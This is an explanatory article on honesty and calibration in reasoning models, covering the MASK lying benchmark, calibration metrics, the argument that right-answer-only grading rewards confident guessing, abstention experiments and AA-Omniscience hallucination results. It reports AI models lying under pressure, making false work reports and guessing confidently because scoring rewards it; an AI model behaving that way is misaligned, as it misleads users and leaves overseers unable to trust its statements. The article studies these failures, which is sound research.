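# Honesty and Calibration in Reasoning Models: Confident Answers, Unverified Claims and Fabricated Reasoning Steps

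## What do accuracy, calibration and honesty mean for a model that reasons before it answers?

Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer it. Researchers who study their honesty and calibration ask whether a model's stated confidence matches how likely its claims are to be right, and whether it accurately reports what it worked out and checked.

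A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program running it draws one. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a vast body of text, then shape it to follow instructions and answer questions in later rounds of training called post-training. A reasoning model learns in post-training to write out a long working, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared a small Llama model with a copy that had extra training on worked reasoning. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, the original wrote a median of about 1,300 tokens and the copy about 9,900.

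Developers usually train a model to reason before it answers through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They collect problems whose final answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a coding task with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, the program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make text like the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is usually a correctness-only reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Neither the working nor the confidence of the wording affects the score. Some smaller models instead learn to reason through distillation, in which developers train them on a larger model's chains of thought.

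Four properties of a model's answers are easy to confuse, and each can fail while the other three hold. Suppose a user asks what year a town's bridge opened, and the right answer is 1912.

An answer is accurate if it agrees with the facts. Suppose the model wrongly answers 1913 to the question about the bridge, states 70% confidence and doesn't claim to have checked. If 70% of all its answers at that confidence level are right, the wrong answer is the only fault.

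A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. The model might believe the answer is 1912 and say so, again without claiming to have checked, but state 99% confidence when only 70% of its answers at that confidence level are right. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, so a reader can't detect this overconfidence from the reply about the bridge alone, which is correct.

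A model is honest when what it states agrees with what it believes or has on record, whether or not the belief is true. Suppose the model answers 1913 whenever the question is worded neutrally. Given instructions for an anniversary brochure that favor 1912, it writes 1912, with a level of confidence that its record supports. The statement is dishonest even though 1912 happens to be correct.

An unverified claim, as the term is used here, is one that a model presents as checked or established when it made no such check or the check does not establish the claim. For example, a model might report that the town archive confirms a bridge's date as 1912 when the entry it opened was about a different bridge with the same name. The year is right, the model's confidence is well calibrated and it states what it believes, but the entry does not support the date. If the model had never opened the archive,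 it would also be dishonest, and its statement would be a false work report, which is an agent's untrue account of what it did.

Researchers do not keep to these distinctions. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use "honesty" as an umbrella term for truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge and more. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, distinguish false claims about the world from false confidence, fabricated reasoning and false attribution, but count all four as deception if they systematically leave the reader with false beliefs. By that definition, an invented citation is deceptive even if nothing in the model represents it as invented. Under the narrower definition of honesty, it is an error, and calling it dishonest requires evidence of a contrary belief or a contrary record.

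### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

It is hard to determine what a model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many supposed honesty tests actually measure accuracy, so a model can appear more honest merely because it has learned more facts. They define a lie as a statement S that differs from the model's belief B and is made with the intent that the receiver believe S. They consider the model inaccurate if B is false, regardless of what it states.

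Each of the 1,500 examples tests a proposition with a known answer, for instance that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The testers send the model a human-written pressure prompt that gives it a reason to state something false, perhaps in a press statement or a grant proposal. They also ask the same question neutrally three times, and add two related questions for yes-or-no propositions. If the neutral answers agree, the testers count them as the model's belief. Otherwise, they treat the model as having no belief. A second language model then converts every reply into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. Honesty is measured by comparing the model's statement under pressure with its belief, and accuracy by comparing its belief with the known answer. In some examples, the model's instructions contain the relevant facts, so the testers don't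 need to elicit a belief.

Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Among ten models that they list, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini fell in between, at 42.9% and 48.6%.

Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic labels in 86.4% of them. They also asked GPT-4o, with the pressure removed, whether its earlier reply had been a lie, and its answers matched the labels in 83.6% of cases. An error in roughly one label in seven is too small to explain the difference between 27% and 63%, but it makes rankings of models with similar scores less reliable. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so an evasive reply counts as no lie, and so does any reply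 on a subject where the model has no stable belief. Scale AI puts such replies at about 25–35% on its *MASK* leaderboard, depending on the model, and acknowledges that unclear beliefs raise the score. MASK also does not test for intent, which its designers wrote into the scenarios, or for what a model leaves out. All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed test fabrication, but only 18% test omission.

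The leaderboard, which Scale AI last updated on 19 September 2025, also gives a rough indication of whether reasoning changes honesty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.1 with its reasoning mode on and 72.3 with it off. The reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about the same (49.5 and 49.1), and o3-mini scored 49.7 at low reasoning effort and 46.8 at high, a gap within the margins of error. These models are old by now, but their results give no grounds for assuming that a model will state what it believes just because it reasons at length.

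### Measuring calibration

Calibration has an exact definition. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence p, the probability that an answer held at p is right equals p. Of 100 answers held at 80%, one expects 80 to be right. Since no one can check this for every possible p from a finite set of answers, the usual measure sorts the answers into groups ("bins") of similar confidence and compares averages. This is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

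ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of answers, |Bₘ| the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) the share of them that are right, and conf(Bₘ) their average confidence. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same wide bin cancel out.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome oᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

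Brier = (1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that states 50% every time scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by stating its true probability. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q. The expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The model's choice of q affects only the squared term, which is zero when q equals p. Rewards for calibration, discussed below, rely on this property.

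If a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence and ten with 60% confidence, and six in each group are right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.3 in the 90% group and matches it in the 60% group. The ECE is therefore ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0 = 0.15. For the Brier score, the squared errors sum to 6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9² = 3.30 in the 90% group and 6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6² = 2.40 in the 60% group. Dividing the total of 5.70 by twenty answers gives a score of 0.285.

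If the model instead states 60% for all twenty answers, its confidence matches the share that are right, twelve of twenty. The ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score improves to 0.24. But the confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to rely on, because it is the same for right and wrong ones. The model lacks discrimination, the tendency of right answers to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers usually measure discrimination by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. In each row below, twelve of the twenty answers are right.

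| Confidence on ten answers, and on the other ten | Right answers in each ten | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 6 and 6 | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.50 |
| 60% and 60% | 6 and 6 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 90% and 30% | 9 and 3 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.81 |
| 99% and 80% | 9 and 3 | 0.295 | 0.279 | 0.81 |

The model in the last row has the worst calibration in the table, although its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as that of the model in the row above. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so inflating them all without changing their order leaves it the same. The Brier score is affected by both poor ordering and wrong confidence levels, but a single score does not show which is responsible. The scores 0.285 and 0.279, for example, are nearly equal but belong to very different models. A paper that reports a gain in "calibration" may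 therefore have improved the levels, the order or both, and readers need at least two of these columns to tell which.

### Reading a model's confidence

All of this presupposes a number for the model's confidence, and there is more than one place to get it.

Token probabilities are the most direct source of a model's confidence. If a question has lettered options, the probabilities the network gives the tokens A, B, C and D when it must choose form a distribution over the answers. The early findings on calibration concern these probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large base models give well-calibrated probabilities to lettered options, and that models can also estimate with some success whether their own answers are true. A year later, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4's base model was highly calibrated on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice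 test across many academic subjects, and that post-training had significantly worsened this calibration.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the finding from option letters to the meanings of free-form answers. It proposes that a base model is calibrated over meanings when it can, in effect, predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts to write. A chain of thought can break that condition, since the answer may emerge only during the reasoning. Measuring the answer's probability after the reasoning does not obviously help, because once the text has concluded that the answer is B, the model will give B a high probability whether or not the argument was sound.

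Measuring agreement among repeated samples avoids the problem of where to look for confidence. If a model answers the same question twenty times and gives 1912 fourteen times, its confidence in 1912 is 70%. The method needs no access to the network's internals, but it takes many times the computation. It also measures stability rather than truth, so a model that makes the same mistake on every run scores 100%. Long chains of thought are harder to compare because two runs may reach the same conclusion through different steps. Gani and colleagues therefore restart the model from successive points in one chain, draw ten short continuations at each, and record how many are consistent with the step the model originally wrote.

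Stated confidence is the probability or verbal degree of certainty that a model attaches to its own answer, usually when asked. It is easy to collect, and for many deployed models it is the only measure of confidence available to outsiders. A looser version infers confidence from the wording of the answer, so that "it must be" counts as more confident than "it could be".

The confidence a model expresses can match its internal confidence without matching its accuracy. Gani and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-8B, a distilled model with eight billion parameters, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. A judge model rated how decisive the wording in its chains of thought was, and the average was 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three internal measures of confidence, based on token probabilities, hidden states (the network's intermediate activations) and resampling,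 averaged between 0.65 and 0.73. The wording was therefore about as confident as the internal measures, but the model answered only 6.3% of the questions correctly. On the AIME problems, it answered 62.8% correctly and its wording scored 0.83. Its accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam was thus about a tenth of its accuracy on AIME, although its wording was less than a fifth less decisive.

These internal figures are averages over the steps of a chain, not probabilities that the final answer is right. The figure based on token probabilities is put on a 0-to-1 scale by a fixed rescaling, so a close match between two averages depends partly on that rescaling. Matching averages can also hide mismatches in individual chains. Across all the models and tasks in the study, the chain-level rank correlation between decisiveness and internal confidence was 0.63 when confidence was measured from token probabilities,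 but only 0.10 when it was measured by resampling. The two methods apparently measure different quantities, so anyone claiming that a model expresses its internal confidence faithfully should name the measure used.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, questions whether stated confidence estimates correctness at all. In his experiment at Google DeepMind, a model answers a question, states its confidence, and only then learns that it may either submit the answer to a user or abstain by replying "I don't know". In four models without reasoning, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones weakly, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. Stated confidence predicted the later choice to submit or abstain considerably better than it predicted correctness, and the same pattern appeared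 in four reasoning models.

If the choice is simply a cut-off applied to stated confidence, then stated confidence would predict the choice well even if it reflected only evidence about the answer. Kumaran tested this by removing from stated confidence whatever it shared with the token probabilities. The remainder still predicted the choice, but its relation to correctness fell to near chance. He concludes that stated confidence reflects readiness to stand by an answer more than evidence for it.

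A model's activations may still contain better evidence of its accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies one direction in activation space that carries a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy and another that governs stated confidence. The two directions are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, so changing the activations along one barely affects the other. Reading the accuracy estimate from the first direction and steering the second to match it improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) notes that most evidence for internal signals of correctness comes from models that do not reason at length, and it examines whether reasoning models have such signals when they answer factual questions.

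If a model states 90% confidence while its activations encode something nearer 40%, that mismatch does not by itself make the statement a lie under the definition in Ren and colleagues. Their test treats whatever the model answers consistently under neutral questioning as its belief, and the model may well answer 90% every time. The statement would then match the belief, and the fault would be that the stated number did not draw on the model's own evidence.

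## Why does grading by right answers alone reward confident guessing?

A test that counts only right answers gives zero to both a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing and sometimes gains a point. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues; preprint September 2025, peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, April 2026) uses this fact to explain why models produce hallucinations, which it defines as plausible falsehoods, often stated with confidence. Half of the argument explains why base models produce falsehoods after pretraining, and the other half explains why many remain after post-training, which should remove them.

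### Errors that pretraining leaves behind

One might expect a model that has read only true statements to produce only true statements. Kalai and colleagues show that this is generally not so, by tying the task of generating statements to the task of classifying them. In the second task, which they call Is-It-Valid, a classifier sees a statement and has to decide whether it is valid. Half of the statements come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The following bound then holds:

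err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of statements it misclassifies, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to statements above the cut-off and the total that the training distribution assigns to them.

The bound follows from the two mistakes the classifier can make, which are accepting errors and rejecting true statements. Each error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts a tenth of all the errors, the model generates those errors more than a tenth of the time. If the true statements it rejects make up a tenth of the training text, a calibrated model must also put a tenth of its probability on statements below the cut-off. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that,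 because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and this amount is small because there are few true statements compared with errors. The rest must fall on errors. The factor of 2 appears because true statements and errors each make up half of the test.

The theorem depends heavily on calibration, meaning that δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss by scaling the probabilities above the cut-off up or down. A small δ is a weaker condition than a low ECE, since it concerns a single cut-off, and it fits the evidence that base models give well-calibrated probabilities to lettered options. A finished system need not meet this condition. For example, a program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in this sense because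 its distribution of replies is very different from that of ordinary text. The theorem therefore makes hallucination inevitable only for base models that fit their training text well.

The bound matters only where classification is hard. Spelling follows patterns, so a model that has learned them can recognize "greatings" as a misspelling of "greetings" and can spot errors even in words it has rarely seen. A person's name and career, however, give no hint of their birthday, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

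How many such facts a model has failed to learn can be estimated from the training text itself. The method goes back to Alan Turing: the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be one never seen before. Suppose a corpus contains a million mentions of birthdays, and 200,000 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. Then roughly a fifth of further mentions would concern people whose birthday the corpus omits. A model that fits the corpus well will go on naming dates at the usual rate, and for these people it has nothing to go on. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already derived a floor of this kind. The 2025 version extends it to models that receive prompts and can decline to answer. With at least 99% probability,

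err ≥ sr − 2/min|E꜀| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate (the share of training examples whose fact occurs only once), N is the number of training examples, and min|E꜀| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. The usual summary is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of them wrong. That is the limit for very large N. With perfect calibration and a singleton rate of 20%, the formula guarantees an error rate of just under 8% for a million examples and about 18% for a hundred million. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate close to sr, so the floor cannot be raised by much.

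*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports controlled simulations in which hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. Miao and Kearns also deliberately made their models less calibrated by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. This is expected from the bound, since a larger δ lowers the floor. The simulations give little indication of how large the effect is in commercial models, whose training text outsiders cannot count.

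Models also make errors when they aren't missing any facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, although the answer can be worked out from the word itself. The model processes the word as a few multi-letter tokens and is bad at counting the letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out letter by letter in its chain of thought and gets 1. Reasoning can therefore remove errors like this, but it cannot recover a birthday that was not in the model's training data. If the model can't search for the date, its only good reply is to abstain.

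### Why a guess beats an honest blank

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but grading by right answers alone rewards guessing instead. Under 0/1 grading, a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p, so answering is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues state formally that abstaining is never the best response to a binary grader, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 10,000 such questions, a guesser would score about 27 points and lose none for the 9,973 wrong dates.

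0/1 grading rewards guessing, regardless of how confident the guess sounds. A grader that requires a specific answer gives no credit for "sometime in autumn" and deducts nothing for stating "September 30" without hedging. A model that learns to do well under such a grader learns to be specific and has no reason to add that it is unsure.

Kalai and colleagues make this argument about benchmarks, the public tests developers use to compare models. Benchmarks affect a model's behavior indirectly, because developers choose and tune their models to score well on them. The correctness-only reward used in RLVR has the same form, but it affects behavior directly because the model is trained on the score. How much this changes models' confidence in practice is an empirical question, covered below in the discussion of training for reasoning.

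The remedy is to penalize wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, then an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − λ(1 − p). This is positive exactly when p > λ/(1 + λ), so a penalty of λ = t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only when p is above a chosen threshold t. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.75 requires a penalty of 3. (The preprint prints 2 for the latter, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two thirds.) The table gives the expected score for answering; abstaining always scores 0.

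| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Kalai and colleagues propose including the confidence threshold t in each question's instructions, which they call an explicit confidence target. If a test penalizes errors without specifying the size of the penalty, a model that often abstains and one that rarely does may each be the best for some penalty, so no ranking between them is fair. When the instructions include the threshold, a single model can in principle do best at every value of t by adjusting when it answers, which they call behavioral calibration. An auditor can check for this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model to state a probability.

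The same rule can appear on other scales. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which is the scheme above multiplied by 1 − t. Adding t to each score gives 1 for right, 0 for wrong and t for abstaining. According to Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Kalai and colleagues propose this last form in their 2026 version. It replaces the penalty for a wrong answer with partial credit for abstaining. Answering scores p on average and abstaining scores t, so answering is better when p is larger than t.

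The preprint left open whether existing models show behavioral calibration, but the 2026 version tests whether they follow such a rule. Moon reports that four frontier models in this case study abstained more often as the stated threshold t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than a model that always abstains. A model can score that low only if the fraction of its answers that are right is below t. So when told to answer only if at least 75% sure, these models were right less than 75% of the time they answered.

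### The effect on a published comparison

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the preprint, gives results for two small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost every question, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer to about half of them. The last two columns apply the penalties derived above to the published percentages, per hundred questions.

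| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | −56 |
| A model that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini leads its successor 24 to 22. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 51 more than the newer model, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. If each wrong answer loses one point, o4-mini falls 47 points behind. A much smaller penalty is enough to reverse the ranking. With a penalty of λ points per wrong answer, the two scores are equal when 22 − 26λ = 24 − 75λ, so the newer model leads whenever λ is above about 0.04.

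The newer model still does slightly worse at t = 0.5 than one that refuses every question, because only 22 of its 48 answers were right. This result deserves little weight, because OpenAI did not tell either model about a penalty, and a model that knew the rule might have abstained more. The two models also differ in many other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of grading. The comparison does show that an accuracy table can hide a near tripling of the error rate.

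### How common is this kind of grading?

Kalai and colleagues checked whether ten widely used benchmarks give any credit for abstaining. Nine grade each item as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest level of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. These cover science questions, mathematics, instruction-following and software repair. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale from 1 to 10. Even under its rubric, an abstention may score below a "fair" reply containing a hallucination. Language models grade four of the ten benchmarks, including WildBench, and may sometimes accept a wrong answer that sounds right.

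The survey covers only ten benchmarks, and some newer tests do subtract points for errors, as described below. But it supports Kalai and colleagues' narrower point that a developer whose model learns to abstain will gain on a few specialized hallucination tests and lose on most of the tests that decide its public ranking. They therefore ask for established benchmarks such as SWE-bench to include confidence targets, and think that adding another hallucination test would not be enough. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT set a precedent by penalizing wrong answers and telling candidates about the penalty.

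### Objections

Little of the scoring argument is new. Under a rule that Moon traces to work by Chow in 1970, a system answers only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold set by the penalty for errors. A field called selective prediction has since studied classifiers that may decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have long studied error penalties, and they credit Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, with stating penalties in the prompt before they did. The objection is therefore correct about the mathematics, but it doesn't affect the practical claim, because fifty years of work on when to abstain had not changed how the best-known benchmarks score an abstention.

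However, the older results are less reassuring than they look, because in selective prediction a program outside the model usually compares a confidence score with the threshold. Under an explicit confidence target, the model has to do this itself, so it needs a usable estimate of its own chance of being right and must then act on it. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes, the scoring rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its true chance.

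Several experiments have tested which of these steps fails. Wu and colleagues gave six models from 2024 multiple-choice questions with stated rewards and penalties. In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best, yet the models refused only 6–42% of a set of graduate-level science questions. When offered the same payoffs as a gamble, with no question to answer, they refused 93–99% of the time. The models could evidently do the arithmetic but did not apply it while also answering a question. With a penalty of 8 on the science questions, using separate prompts for the answer, the confidence and the decision raised the average score from −3.47 to −1.31, still well below the zero that a model would get by refusing everything.

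Newer models show much the same rigidity. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the stated penalty for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100 and found that models, including GPT-5-mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2, still answered nearly every question. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Scores improved when the researchers made that decision for each model by applying the optimal threshold to its stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 went from −0.61 to −0.03 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

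Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful knowledge of their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. This benchmark provides little evidence that they have this knowledge. The ten models' expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, which is very poor, and none of the models reached a score of zero even with the outside threshold. At such penalties, almost any rule that makes a model abstain more will raise its score, whether or not its confidence is informative.

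A model that abstains often may still not be responding to the confidence threshold. Moon tested the wording of the 2026 version on twelve versions of small open models, with three to eight billion parameters. Adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models were responding to the option to abstain and not to the threshold. In a further test, Moon told them the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they didn't have to estimate their own confidence, and they still barely responded to the threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found that wording matters a great deal.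 A prompt that worked for GPT-4o left the smaller Gemma 3 27b abstaining on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%.

These results show that changing the scoring has limited effect by itself. Stating a threshold in the prompt will not make an existing model comply with it, although the frontier models in the 2026 case study moved in the right direction. Training on the rule is more promising but difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to train a model on varying targets, after which its hallucination rate hardly changed from one target to another. It also cites an argument that a single model lacks the capacity to perform well under every error penalty at once, which would make ideal behavioral calibration unattainable.

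Under 0/1 grading, answering is the best choice whatever the model's chance p of being right, so a model gains nothing from knowing p, and a developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to improve that knowledge. Penalizing wrong answers makes the knowledge useful. OpenAI adds that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answer. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can safely decline a question in that language, whereas a model that knows some must judge how far to trust itself.

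Users may also prefer confident answers, which the scoring argument doesn't take into account. A company whose customers dislike being told "I don't know" would have a reason to keep its model guessing even if leaderboards stopped rewarding it. A chatbot that declines half of all factual questions, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA, might well lose users to one that doesn't. An explicit confidence target partly addresses this concern, because someone who wants a best guess can set t = 0, while a hospital could set t high. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the right penalty depends on the user and the use, and that benchmark thresholds will be somewhat arbitrary. They also note that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories. When a model is unsure of someone's birthday, naming only the season may be more welcome than refusing to answer and more honest than guessing a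 date.

The strongest objection is that the argument doesn't show how many of a deployed model's errors result from the way tests are graded. Its pretraining half proves a lower bound on the errors of base models, and its scoring half proves which strategy maximizes a test-taker's score. OpenAI itself writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". If models guessed strategically to raise their scores, announcing a different scoring rule should change their behavior, but it hardly did in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. That result fits better with a habit fixed in training. Training and selecting models for accuracy would produce such a habit, so the result is compatible with the thesis. But the habit could also come from human raters who favor helpful replies, or from training text in which people seldom write that they don't know something.

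The example of gpt-5-thinking-mini suggests that developers don't have to follow these incentives. OpenAI released the model even though it abstained on 52% of the questions and gave up two points of accuracy, when the leading benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. Some errors can also remain under any confidence threshold. A model that has absorbed a common misconception from its training text, or that miscounts letters because of how it processes words, may be 95% sure of a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, the model would be following the rule correctly by giving that answer.

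## How do tests score confident errors, and how do current models do?

Some tests do subtract points for wrong answers. One is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It tests what models know without looking anything up, and whether they admit when they don't know.

### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and reworded or dropped ambiguous ones. The designers tried each question on models from many developers and used the results to keep the set hard. They intend only experts in the field to be able to answer the questions. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

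The models have no search engine or other tools, and are instructed to give just the answer. The prompt includes a note that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but not how much better, so it lacks the explicit confidence target that Kalai and colleagues propose. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coal question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that admits ignorance but suggests two possible answers counts as not attempted, even if one of them is right. The grades therefore reflect whether a model commits to an answer, but not how confident it sounds.

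If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining replies, the main score is

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, so by the threshold formula given earlier, answering pays when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that abstains on every question scores 0. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate:

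Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer when it could have abstained, counting only the questions it failed to get right. It differs from the share of all questions that the model gets wrong and from the share of its answers that are wrong. The invented models below are each asked 100 questions and give no partially correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Index | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers given |
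|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 18 | 2 | 62 | 90% | 18% |
| B | 40 | 12 | 48 | 28 | 20% | 23% |
| C | 2 | 1 | 97 | 1 | 1% | 33% |

Model A has the highest accuracy and by far the highest hallucination rate. It answers most questions correctly, but it guesses on 18 of the 20 questions outside its knowledge. Even so, an answer from A is more likely to be correct than one from B or C.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose B learns the answers to 30 of the 48 questions it abstained on, and nothing else changes. It still gives 12 wrong answers, but the number of questions it fails to get right falls from 60 to 30, so its hallucination rate doubles from 20% to 40%. The measure is useful for judging how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, but it's a poor guide to how many false statements a user will see.

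The results at the benchmark's launch in November 2025 include a case of this kind. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had an accuracy of only 16% but a hallucination rate of 26%, and Jackson and colleagues class it among the more reliable models. At these rates, out of 100 questions, Haiku answered about 16 correctly and 22 incorrectly, while GPT-5 answered about 39 correctly and 49 incorrectly. Haiku made far fewer errors in total, but when either model gave a definite answer, it was right a little over 40% of the time.

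Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero, the score a program would get by always replying "I don't know". Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Among models whose size is public, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. The best model also varied by field. GPT-5.1 led in business, Grok 4 in health, and Claude 4.1 Opus in law and software engineering.

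### The standings in November 2026

Artificial Analysis moved to a new version of the benchmark in October 2026 and now calls the index a net score. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gave these standings at the start of November.

| Measure | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (highest effort), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (next effort setting), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
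| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

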